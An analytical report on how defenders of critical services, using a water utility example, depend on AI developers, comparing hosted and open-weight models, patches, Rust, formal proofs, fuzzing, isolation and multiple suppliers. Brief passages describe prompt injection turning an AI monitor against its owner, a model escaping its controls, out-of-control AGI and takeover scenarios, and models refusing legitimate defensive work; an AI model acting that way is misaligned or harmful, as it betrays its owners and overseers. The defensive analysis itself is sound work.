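Defenders have few suppliers to choose from. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 then overtook it on hacking tasks. Both are Chinese, as is DeepSeek. American open-weight models exist, and GPT-OSS-120b did very well in AISLE's tests, but Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3 scored 18% in Semgrep's June run, less than half of GLM-5.2's score. A defender who turns to open weights because the American government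 might cut off Claude is currently likely to rely on companies answerable to the Chinese government. The defender's own government could also ban the model, and a law-abiding utility would then have to stop using it while criminals carried on.

Developers may not release the weights of future models. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for safety testing because the model had become better at hacking. Axios reported that the company was also setting up tiered access for selected security partners, much like the American programmes. Z.ai later released the weights, but a company that has delayed one release for safety could withhold a later one altogether, and security vendors would then have to apply to a Chinese developer for access instead of an American one.

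Open-weight developers may also depend on closed ones. Graphistry's researchers suggested that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 partly on the output of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a method called distillation. Axios reported no proof from them, and Z.ai did not respond. If they are right, tighter control over American models would also slow the development of open-weight models, and a defender running GLM on its own server would still rely indirectly on OpenAI and Anthropic.

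### Should more developers release weights?

The security researcher Joshua Saxe wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that attackers already have good ones and are unlikely to rely heavily on hosted models, where dedicated teams watch for them, so restrictions mostly affect defenders. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check software before they release it. He thinks they also have more to gain from AI, because a skilled team could already break into almost any organisation without it.

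Saxe accepts that new American open-weight releases would help some attackers, but he thinks the greater danger is that models China indirectly controls could end up running commands on servers throughout the democracies. Stopping the spread of these abilities would take more cooperation between the US and China than he expects. He therefore wants monitored, hosted models to be widely available, along with more open releases.

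His argument about suppliers is the strongest part because it doesn't depend on defenders outpacing attackers. His argument about numbers is weaker because, although defenders have more chips in total, the utility has none, and an attacker can choose to target it. The Chinese state-backed group that Anthropic caught in 2025 did most of its work on a hosted model, which suggests that monitoring still catches some capable attackers.

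The strongest argument against wider release is that nobody can undo it. AISI notes that the developer of a hosted model can improve its safeguards, ban abusers or withdraw the model, but permanently loses these options after an open release. Releasing a frontier model's weights would also immediately end the defenders' lead. Any criminal who rented a server could use the model to find flaws and exploit them while the utility waited for its next maintenance window. Saxe himself says that what matters is who adopts the new abilities and how fast, and a small utility would adopt them more slowly than attackers.

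Giving both sides the same model doesn't reliably favour the defender either. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested open-weight and closed models on attack and repair in five non-public software environments. The models did better at repair than at attack in only two of the five. After a repair had stopped the first exploit, another one still succeeded in 92 of 524 further tests.

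Saxe wrote on 1 July, before the attack on Hugging Face and the October wave of disclosures, that no crisis had come. Lambert, who follows open models closely, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. After the October disclosures he largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous about it. The events don't settle the argument, because disclosures also happen when defenders find and repair flaws.

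American developers could meet Saxe's main concern with less risk by releasing models about as capable as the open-weight ones already in circulation, since attackers would gain little from another model of that strength. Defenders would get a second supplier and an independent check on Chinese models. They still wouldn't gain a lead over attackers, who can use any open-weight model too.

### Relying on past favours

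A vendor that uses an open-weight model depends on a developer's past decision to release it. This is a real improvement, because Z.ai can't reverse the release of GLM-5.3 in the middle of a break-in. But the vendor still isn't independent in the strict sense of needing no developer's cooperation at all, because it relied on that release and will need another each time its model falls too far behind.

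How soon that happens depends on the job. Suppose every developer stopped releasing weights in January 2027. Two years later, GLM-5.3 could still read the utility's logs, decode an ordinary script and list the passwords to replace. It would have trouble with disguises created using newer models, but many intruders would still use familiar methods. It would become outdated much sooner as a tool for finding flaws in the pump software. Criminals would have used the same model on the same program for two years, and a reckless developer's newer model might find flaws that GLM-5.3 can't. The remaining benefit would be the patches the vendor had made with GLM-5.3 in its early months.

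## Which defences keep working if no developer cooperates?

If every AI developer stopped cooperating, the patch to the pump software's login check would keep working, but the utility would lose the hosted model that sorts its alerts. Alert sorting is a continuing service, because new logs arrive every night and have to be read.

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that organisations use frontier models to find and patch flaws, and then install AI defences that watch for attacks all the time. CSIS adds that organisations will have to keep updating these defences as attackers change their methods. Unlike a patch, an AI defence is also vulnerable to planted text that the model treats as an instruction. An attacker can use such text to make the model reveal private data or even work against its owner.

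A defence that depends on a continuing service can fail suddenly and almost completely when the service ends. Suppose the utility's conventional monitoring software raises 2,000 alerts a night, and a model passes 20 of them to an analyst. At eight minutes per alert, the analyst can check 60 in a shift, so without the model 97% of the alerts would go unread.

### How patches lose value

An installed patch stays in place while the program around it changes. Google (2024), explaining its security work on the Android operating system, cites research that found most vulnerabilities in new or recently changed code. In code that nobody touches, flaws gradually disappear as people find and fix them. If the average flaw lasts 2.5 years, which is typical of Google's own projects, the share of the original flaws left after *t* years is:

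> e^(−t ÷ 2.5)

About 13.5% of the flaws remain after five years, so the code has roughly 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than when it was new. With the longer flaw lifetimes found in the outside research, it has 3.4 times fewer.

A vendor that scans its program once with an AI model and then keeps adding features will accumulate new flaws. Suppose the program has 100 flaws and the vendor patches the 80 that the model finds. If new features add 15 flaws a year and nobody finds them, the program will have 50 unpatched flaws after two years, even though every patch still works.

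The formula also assumes that the people searching don't get much better at finding flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. At Google's rate, a flaw has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of lasting that long. OpenBSD isn't a Google project, but the more likely explanation is that earlier methods couldn't find some flaws, so their number hardly fell. If attackers get a model that can find 40 flaws in the pump software that neither side could find before, the vendor has 90 open flaws instead of 50.

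Protections that make flaws harder to exploit can become less effective in the same way. Apple spent five years building a hardware feature that blocks attacks on memory errors. A small team bypassed it in under a week with help from Claude Mythos, according to *Claude Mythos Helped Researchers Exploit Apple’s Flagship Security Feature* (Witts, 2026). The feature may still stop weaker attackers, but a defence that works by making attacks difficult protects less as AI makes them easier. Defences that remove a whole class of flaws should stay effective longer.

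### Memory-safe languages

In the older languages C and C++, programmers manage the computer's memory by hand. A programmer might reserve space for a 64-character user name and forget to check the length of what is entered. A longer name then overwrites whatever is stored next to it, and an attacker who chooses the text carefully can sometimes take control of the program. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent this with automatic checks, some before the program runs and some while it runs. In *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, calls such languages the "most comprehensive mitigation" for memory errors.

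Android is the best-documented case. Google began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages around 2019, when memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that their share was 24% in 2024 and fell below 20% in 2025. Google left most of the old code alone, and its flaws became fewer as they were found and fixed.

Google found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw, in code that people have had less time to search, and Google is assessing its own product. But even if Google has missed 99 of every 100 such flaws in its Rust code, the rate would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the C and C++ rate.

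Moving to Rust is harder for some organisations than for others. At Google, Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and engineers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. The pump software's vendor would first have to train its programmers, and it may depend on libraries that nobody has converted. According to ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*, CISA and the National Security Agency concede that moving old systems and outside libraries isn't always possible.

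Memory-safe languages also leave gaps. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for some of the checks. Carlini and colleagues describe a memory flaw that Mythos Preview found in an unsafe operation, inside a program that isolates cloud customers from one another. The model couldn't turn the flaw into a working exploit.

The bigger gap for the utility is that its login flaw isn't a memory error. A Rust program can be memory-safe and still fail to check the password. According to CPO Magazine, memory errors have fallen from about 70% of Microsoft's vulnerabilities in 2016 to 50% in more recent studies, so half are now of other kinds.

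### Formal verification

A mathematical proof can rule out logic errors as well. Engineers write a specification, which states exactly what the program must do, and then prove that the code meets it for every possible input, not just the inputs somebody has tested.

The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), which controls which programs may use which parts of memory. Heiser (2026), one of its creators, writes that its verification is still unrivalled and that organisations use it in security- and safety-critical systems. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the proofs rule out buffer overflows (such as the one caused by the oversized user name), memory leaks and several other common errors in the kernel.

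If the pump computer used seL4, the remote-access program and the pump controls could run in separate compartments. An intruder who took over the remote-access program couldn't break through the kernel to reach the controls. But the intruder could still send any command the program is allowed to send, which may be enough to stop the pumps.

This assurance was expensive. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says it verified 7,500 lines of C with 200,000 lines of proof, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. The project took about 25 person-years, including a lot of research that later projects need not repeat. At $150,000 a year for an engineer, that is $3.75 million, or $500 per line of code. Verifying Android's 5 million lines of Rust at the same pace would take more than 16,000 person-years. The effort varies between projects, though. CompCert, a verified program that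 translates C into machine instructions, took about three person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out where errors could remain. The proofs assume that the hardware works and that a few hundred lines of low-level code are correct. They don't cover about 1,200 lines of start-up code, or secrets that leak through the time an operation takes.

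Specifications can also be incomplete. If the vendor proves that nobody can log in without the right password but leaves the password reset page out of the specification, the proof is valid, but criminals can still get in through that page.

### Fuzzing

Most vendors will keep searching for flaws, because they can't afford to prove much of their code correct or rewrite it soon. Fuzzing lets them search without a language model, and it could find more than half of the planted flaws in DARPA's competition. But it needs computing time and staff to deal with the results. Google says that companies have to keep pressing their teams to run fuzzers and fix the flaws they find, and as a result much code goes untested.

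Even thorough fuzzing misses a lot. FFmpeg, a library for processing video, is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, yet Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a flaw there that every fuzzer had missed for 16 years. Triggering it took a kind of video that random changes would hardly ever produce. Fuzzers also mostly look for crashes, so they tend to miss flaws that don't cause one, such as a login check that admits the wrong person.

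### Isolation, login keys and manual operation

The utility can also limit what an attacker can do with an unfixed flaw. *CI Fortify* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, encourages operators of critical services to be able to cut vital systems off from all other networks for three months and keep the service running. CISA launched an initiative of the same name in May 2026 (American Hospital Association, 2026). Under it, operators should plan to work without reliable internet access, vendors or service providers (TechInformed, *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*). A plan that meets this standard would also cover the loss of an AI developer.

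The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), written with agencies from allied countries, describes how to disconnect in stages. In its example, a fictional electricity company first blocks remote access for staff working from home, then remote access from its own premises, then all links between its office and control networks. It next cuts links to other companies' control systems, and finally runs its vital systems in isolation. At the water utility, the first stage alone would stop an outsider from reaching the faulty login check.

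That stage also stops the technicians from adjusting the pumps from home. If somebody has to be on site for eight hours every night, three months of isolation takes 728 hours of work. Two technicians on 40-hour weeks work 1,040 hours in that time, so the night shifts would take up 70% of their hours. Preparation costs money too, because the control network needs its own switches, backup services and login servers, separate from the office's.

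The 2026 guide gives no figure for how many attacks isolation prevents, and it warns that isolation creates new risks. Isolated systems fall behind on patches, and outsiders can see less of what happens on them. Staff have to carry files in on removable drives, which may be infected, and the machine that scans the drives may lack updates. Isolation also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

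Disconnecting would also cut off a hosted model that reads the control network's logs, perhaps during an attack it was meant to detect. The logs could still reach the model through a data diode, a device that here would send data out but let none in. The guide says that diodes may keep some data flowing during isolation, but advises operators to get expert help because a badly installed one can disrupt operations.

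Hardware login keys protect against stolen passwords. The key's answer to a login request works only for the genuine site, so a technician who falls for a convincing fake page gives the attacker nothing reusable. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025) directs operators to use this kind of login. The keys are cheap, and better AI-written phishing messages don't weaken them, but the keys don't stop an attacker who uses a flaw to skip the login check.

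Offline backups and manual operation help after everything else has failed. An intruder on the network can't delete a backup that isn't connected to it. But a backup can't undo the theft of data, and one made after the break-in may bring back the intruder's tools. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA advises operators to practise replacing broken systems and running the service by hand. The law firm Crowell & Moring stresses drills over written plans in its guide, *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. It also advises operators to look for recovery steps that need a licensing server or the office network, which may be down at the same time.

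### Using a frontier model once

Cost is the main obstacle to proofs and safer languages, and AI can reduce it. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* combined specially trained language models with conventional proof tools. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. In another experiment, reported in *Formal Proof with LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026), ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 helped produce 78,277 lines of checked proof in 19 working days. Those proofs covered textbook mathematics, where the models could build on existing libraries, so proofs about software may well take longer.

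Suppose the vendor wants an 800-line login check that is proven correct. By hand, at seL4's pace, this would take about 2.7 person-years. At 27 lines of proof per line of code, the proof would run to some 21,000 lines, which would take five days at Kaliszyk's pace. Even at a tenth of that pace, it would take about two months.

The vendor's engineers first write the specification. For example, it might require the program to verify both the password and the login key before giving anyone a session, with the same rule for password resets. A frontier model then writes the code and a proof that it meets the specification. A proof checker, which is a conventional program that runs on an ordinary computer, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. The checker for seL4's main proofs has a small trusted core, and a separate small program can check its work. Finally, an engineer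 confirms that the model hasn't weakened the specification or added an assumption just to make the proof easier. This check needs a person who understands the system, because a proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

If the developer closes the vendor's account, the proof still holds and the vendor can recheck it at any time. The vendor would need help only if it changed the login code, because a change may break the proof. An older model or an engineer might be able to repair the proof. If not, the vendor can keep using the proven version of the code.

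Relying on a model for this is much safer than relying on one for nightly monitoring. If access ends halfway through the project, the old login check stays in use and the work is late, whereas a monitoring service stops protecting the utility that same night. The vendor also doesn't have to trust the model, because a proof checker rejects a faulty proof. When a model that reads logs misses an intrusion, its report looks like a correct one. Nor does the defender's model have to be better than the attackers', because, as Lohn noted, even a far stronger model can only attack the assumptions behind a proof.

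Translating old C code into Rust gives a weaker version of this protection. Rust's tools can check the new code for memory errors without the model, except in unsafe blocks. They don't check that the new program behaves like the old one, so the vendor also needs thorough tests. A faithful translation would still copy the login flaw. A vendor that expects to have a frontier model for only a month would do well to use some of that time to write proofs for the few pieces of code that face the internet.

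### The measures compared

The table shows how much each measure relies on a developer for access, permission, and a lead over attackers' models. "None" means that no developer can take the measure away, but it doesn't indicate how well the measure works. Fuzzing, for example, has "none" in every column but would miss the login flaw.

| Measure | Access | Permission | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly alert sorting by a hosted model | Continuing | Continuing | Continuing |
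| Scanning every new release with a hosted model | Continuing | Continuing | Continuing |
| Alert sorting by an open-weight model on one's own machines | Once | Mostly none | Continuing |
| Installed patch for a flaw that a hosted model found | Once | Once | Once |
| Old code that a hosted model translated into a memory-safe language | Once | Once | None |
| Proof that a hosted model wrote and a conventional program checked | Once | Once | None |
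| New code that people write in a memory-safe language | None | None | None |
| Proof that people write | None | None | None |
| Conventional fuzzing | None | None | None |
| Isolation and hardware login keys | None | None | None |
| Offline backups and manual operation | None | None | None |

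## How much are these defences worth if the worst case comes?

If the utility's monitoring service has run smoothly for three years, the technicians have good evidence about ordinary years. They have much less evidence about the worst case, in which a reckless developer's model is at least as good as anyone else's and attackers are using it. The service needs a cooperative developer every night, and whatever brings about the worst case may also stop that developer from helping. The argument can be set out in four steps:

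1. People choose a defender-side measure to protect themselves in a world with a reckless developer.
2. A measure that relies on a frontier model works only if another developer is willing to help defenders, free to do so, and far enough ahead of the attackers.
3. Such developers may be scarcer in a world with a reckless developer than in other worlds.
4. The measure's average usefulness therefore overstates its worth in the world for which people chose it.

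The third step is only a possibility, so the conclusion is too. Nobody has measured whether help is scarcer in the worst case.

### What a shortage would do to the value

Suppose, using invented numbers, that defenders can get a useful model with probability 0.8 overall, but only 0.3 in the worst case. A measure that relies completely on the model, such as nightly alert sorting, then delivers an average of 80% of its full value overall and 30% in the worst case. A planner who used the overall average would overestimate the measure's worst-case value by a factor of about 2.7 (0.8 ÷ 0.3).

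Moderate changes could cause the steep drop from 0.8 to 0.3. If the developer is willing to help, free to do so and far enough ahead with probability 0.93 each, and the three are independent, all of them hold with probability 0.8. If each probability falls to 0.67, the result is 0.3.

Defenders would hardly notice the problem in ordinary times. Suppose the worst case makes up a tenth of possible futures and the overall probability that help is available is 0.8. In the other nine tenths, the probability is then 0.86. Even if help were never available in the worst case, the overall probability would fall only to 0.77.

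Lasting fixes soften the effect. If *L* is the share of the benefit that is already in lasting fixes, and *p* is the probability of help in the worst case, then:

> worth in the worst case = L + (1 − L) × p

If half the benefit is in lasting fixes, the measure is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 of its full value, not 0.3. Its average worth is 0.9, so the planner overvalues it by a factor of only 1.4. But this assumes the fixes work as well against the reckless developer's model as against weaker ones. If that model found ways around half of them, the measure would be worth 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. Proofs should keep more of their value than patches in that case.

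The difference between the average and the worst case can change what a utility ought to buy. Suppose a monitoring service that relies entirely on a hosted model is worth 100 points when it works, and isolating the pumps is worth 50 points whether or not any developer helps. If the service is worth 80 points on average but 30 in the worst case, it is the better choice on average, but isolation is better in the worst case. If half the service's benefit came from lasting fixes, the service would be worth 65 points in the worst case, more than isolation.

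A less reliable measure can still be worth a lot if the harm it might prevent is large. A 30% chance of preventing a $100 million disaster is worth $30 million, while an 80% chance of preventing a $10 million one is worth $8 million. The argument is therefore a reason to plan for the measure's failure in the worst case, but not necessarily to stop paying for it.

### Who is planning for the worst case?

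The first premise is false for many buyers. The vendor of the pump software patches its login check because ordinary criminals attack utilities every year, and it would patch it even if every AI developer were careful, so the average is roughly the right figure for that vendor.

The worst-case figure is the right one for people who treat cyber defence as insurance against a reckless developer. For example, a government might decide it can do without strict controls on AI development because its utilities and banks will be well defended. It would then be relying on those defences in the situation where the controls were missing. If it judged the defences by their average value, it could drop controls it needs.

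### Does the careful developer have to be ahead?

The second premise requires a lot of the cooperative developer, and Buterin has argued that defenders can manage with less. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills most people with biological weapons. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. This argument works well for protections that only have to be good enough, such as an air filter or a proven login check. It is weaker for flaw-finding, because the attacker may need only one flaw that the second-best model missed.

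Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more general idea in 2019, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who has it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

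In Christiano's version, people with their own AI could do anything that an AI with harmful goals and similar resources could do to gain influence over the long-run future. If those people control most of the world's resources, they should keep most of the influence. The careful developer then doesn't need a lead, but its AI must be about as capable as the harmful one and must serve the people who use it. Christiano assumes that these people can get such an AI, which is the point in doubt in the vendor's case. In a later discussion, he worried that people might hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

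The assumption is also about shares of influence, which is not quite what a water utility cares about. If criminals with 1% of the world's computing power stop a town's pumps, defenders with the other 99% could copy their strategy and break into the criminals' computers, but that wouldn't restore the town's water.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave careful developers a larger role. He compared AI development to racing through a minefield, where one careless runner can set off a mine that kills everyone. He hoped that careful developers could "contain" the careless ones, partly by deploying safe AI to find and patch security holes. He argued that if defenders everywhere did this, a dangerous AI of similar strength would find fewer holes to exploit.

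Karnofsky worked this out for an imaginary company, Magma, which has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy a comparable system. He also assumed that Magma is a good actor and therefore willing to help. The lead over open-weight models that AISI measured is four to seven months, mostly below Magma's range, although Karnofsky was discussing far more powerful systems and a different kind of rival.

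Even a well-meaning Magma would not help defenders at first. Until it trusts its own model, it has to weigh the danger of deploying it against the danger that somebody less careful deploys one first. So the vendor might have no access to the model during the months when a reckless release is most likely. Karnofsky also allowed that attack might be so much easier than defence that dangerous systems would cause a catastrophe even if safe systems had several times their resources. In that case, he thought governments might have to suppress dangerous AI projects. Suppression acts on the reckless developer, so it is no longer a defender-side measure.

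Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, was more pessimistic about what a careful developer could achieve with a lead. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. He doubted that people with a powerful AI under their control would use it forcefully enough to stop an out-of-control one. He thought they would want to obey the law, might not trust their own AI to act freely, and would have to persuade many other people to cooperate. Max Ra, a reader of his work, quoted a passage listing things an out-of-control AGI could do that a good one would not, such as stealing resources, spreading disinformation and causing blackouts.

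Byrnes's objection applies to the pump example even without AGI. A careful developer's model might find the login flaw and write a perfect patch within an hour, but it couldn't legally break into a thousand utilities to install the patch. A criminal group's model can break into all of them without permission. Although the developer is willing to help, its lead is of limited use because each utility has to agree to the repair and schedule it.

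Buterin, Christiano, Karnofsky and Byrnes were considering much larger dangers than attacks on one utility, so their conclusions don't apply directly here. Still, they show that the second premise is too strict for some measures, since a second-best model can produce a proof. It is too weak for others, since even the best model won't help a utility that can't install the model's patches in time.

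### Is help scarcer when a developer is reckless?

Two reasons support the third premise. If one developer skips its precautions, competition is probably fierce, and developers under that pressure have fewer chips and engineers to spare for defenders. Careful testing also takes time, so a careful developer is more likely to fall behind.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a talk that "locust-like" values, meaning the pursuit of growth and power for their own sake, might eventually outcompete better ones, even after people have learned to make AI do what they intend. A developer that sets aside computing power for hospitals and utilities is at a similar disadvantage against one that uses all of its own for its next model.

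Government action could make help even scarcer. A government frightened by new hacking abilities will find it easiest to restrict the developers that obey it. The American order of June 2026 interrupted service from a company that wanted to help defenders, and a similar order could do little to stop a reckless developer abroad.

But a visible threat can also produce more help. Anthropic started Project Glasswing because it thought its new model was dangerous, and OpenAI gave OpenCode's investigators better access while attackers were still trying to get in. In July 2026 the White House launched an AI clearinghouse with private companies to deal with software vulnerabilities, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. If most governments and developers respond like this, the average could understate how much help defenders would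 get.

The competition argument may also be too simple. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, rejected the common view that every developer wishes it could slow down but feels forced to race. If some companies are reckless by choice, their recklessness is weaker evidence that the others are under pressure. Anthropic has an interest in the idea that a company can race responsibly, but the point is reasonable.

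The premise is most convincing when the reckless developer is ahead, because every cooperative developer is then behind it. If the reckless developer instead trails and carelessly releases the weights of an older model, the cooperative developers are still ahead and may be as willing to help as before. A single figure such as 0.3 combines these two cases, so a defender would do better to estimate them separately.

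### Can profit replace goodwill?

Security teams pay for models, and a developer that refuses to sell to them loses their business to a competitor. This gives developers a reason to sell protection to water utilities even if they don't care about them. If this incentive is enough to keep developers cooperating, defenders don't need to worry about whether a developer's leaders are kind or will still be in charge next year.

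Events in 2026 give this reply a good deal of support. Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for security customers, and both created access tiers for defenders whose work their ordinary safeguards would block. The commercial incentive could also grow stronger in the worst case, because demand for defence would rise sharply and the developer's own data centres would need protection from the same attackers. Even a developer that was careless about safety might sell its model to both sides, so defenders would at least have the same tool as the criminals.

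Profit is a less dependable motive when computing power is short. If every bank and hospital wants a model to search its logs in the same week, the developer can raise its prices or serve its largest customers first. The water utility would probably be among the last served. A developer might also earn more by using its best model to build the next one, or decide that the profit from a defender's account isn't worth the risk of a lawsuit if a criminal steals the account.

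Karnofsky listed commercial products that find and patch security holes as one way a careful company could help. But he thought ordinary market incentives wouldn't produce many of the other steps he wanted, such as slowing down to test a model or sharing safety research with rivals. Those steps affect whether a developer is still safe and ahead when the worst case arrives.

Commercial interest also can't make a government permit a sale or give the developer a better model. In the invented example, help in the worst case needed three conditions with probability 0.67 each, for a combined probability of about 0.3. If profit made the developer certain to be willing, the probability of help would rise to 0.67 × 0.67, or about 0.45. That is a real improvement, but the argument from commercial interest can't support a much higher figure.

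### Any one of several developers is enough

The best reply to the whole argument is that defenders need only one cooperative developer at a time. If Anthropic withdraws a model, a vendor can use OpenAI's or Google's instead. If three suppliers are each unavailable 20% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three are unavailable at once only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

Engineers who design safety equipment are suspicious of such calculations because backup parts often fail together, which they call a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* divides the shared cause into a root cause, which makes a part fail, and a coupling factor, which exposes several parts to that root cause. Its examples of coupling factors include shared design, software and maintenance staff.

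A simple way to estimate the effect is the beta-factor model, in which a share β of each part's failures comes from a cause that disables all the parts at once. If *Q* is the chance that one supplier is unavailable and there are *n* suppliers, then:

> chance that all fail ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

If half of each supplier's 20% chance of failure comes from a shared cause (β = 0.5), the chance that all three fail together is about 0.1 + 0.1³, or 10%. That is more than twelve times the chance if they failed independently. The table shows how the result changes with β and with two more suppliers.

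| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | All three suppliers fail | All five suppliers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

Once a tenth of the failures have a common cause, adding a fourth and fifth supplier hardly helps. Finding a supplier that the common cause wouldn't affect is more useful.

A β of one half is high by engineering standards. Rausand and Lundteigen report that the checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values between 0.5% and 10% depending on the component, and that an older checklist goes no higher than 30%. However, those values are for equipment whose parts designers can separate. Nobody has designed the AI industry so that its suppliers fail separately, and there are too few cases to estimate β from experience.

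The model is also crude, because it leaves out causes that would disable two suppliers but not the third. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, notes this limitation in its handbook for assessing risk, but says the model can be useful when information on shared failures is scarce.

The handbook also describes how parts that look different can fail together. In 1998 the Sequoyah nuclear plant had trouble with backup water pumps, some driven by electric motors and others by a turbine. Both kinds failed because of their packing, the material that seals the moving shaft, so the different drives didn't give the plant the protection they should have. The NRC likewise warns that a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design, and two AI companies can also have the same weakness.

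### What could stop several suppliers at once?

The most obvious shared cause is a government. On 26 June 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were limiting their newest models to customers the US government had approved, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026). According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, OpenAI's restriction reportedly arose from concerns similar to those behind the order against Anthropic. In Rausand and Lundteigen's terms, the root cause was concern about the models' hacking abilities, and the coupling factor was that both companies are subject to the US government.

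The arrangement seems to have outlasted the emergency. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CNBC's report relied on two anonymous sources, and a White House official told the network that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases.

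Defenders would have had trouble predicting this. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026) that earlier statements and a recent executive order had suggested the administration would not license models. By October the federal government had a framework for model releases but had not published it. Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. A British hospital with accounts at both companies couldn't tell how independent its two suppliers were.

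Other shared causes are plausible, though there is less evidence for them:

- *A common weakness.* Someone could find a way around safeguards that works on several companies' models, and all of them might tighten their filters in the same week.
- *A frightening incident.* If one developer's model escaped its controls, others with similar training methods might pause their own models.
- *Shared clouds and chips.* Several developers may rent servers from the same cloud company or depend on the same chip maker, so one outage or supply problem could affect them all.
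- *A deliberate attack.* A criminal group that knew defenders relied on three AI services would have a reason to disrupt all three before attacking the utilities.
- *A rush of customers.* A large wave of break-ins could overload every supplier at once, even if all of them wanted to help.

Models from different developers can also refuse the same defenders. The letter *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a team that met refusals from both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

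Additional suppliers help defenders least when a reckless developer has the leading model, because every cooperative developer is then behind it. Several weaker models may together find more flaws than any one alone, since different models miss different bugs, but they may still all miss a flaw that the leading model can find.

Having several suppliers still improves access. Suppose that in the worst case each of three suppliers is unavailable 70% of the time, and half of that comes from a shared cause. The shared cause then stops all three 35% of the time. In the remaining 65%, each supplier fails independently with probability 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or about 54%, so all three are down for about 16% of that remaining time. In total, no supplier is available about 45% of the time, so the vendor can use at least one model about 55% of the time, compared with 30% if it had only one supplier.

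The vendor can improve on this by choosing suppliers that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. A European hosted model would protect it against an order from Washington only if the model didn't run on an American cloud. An open-weight model on the vendor's own server would also keep working during a cloud outage or a rush of customers.
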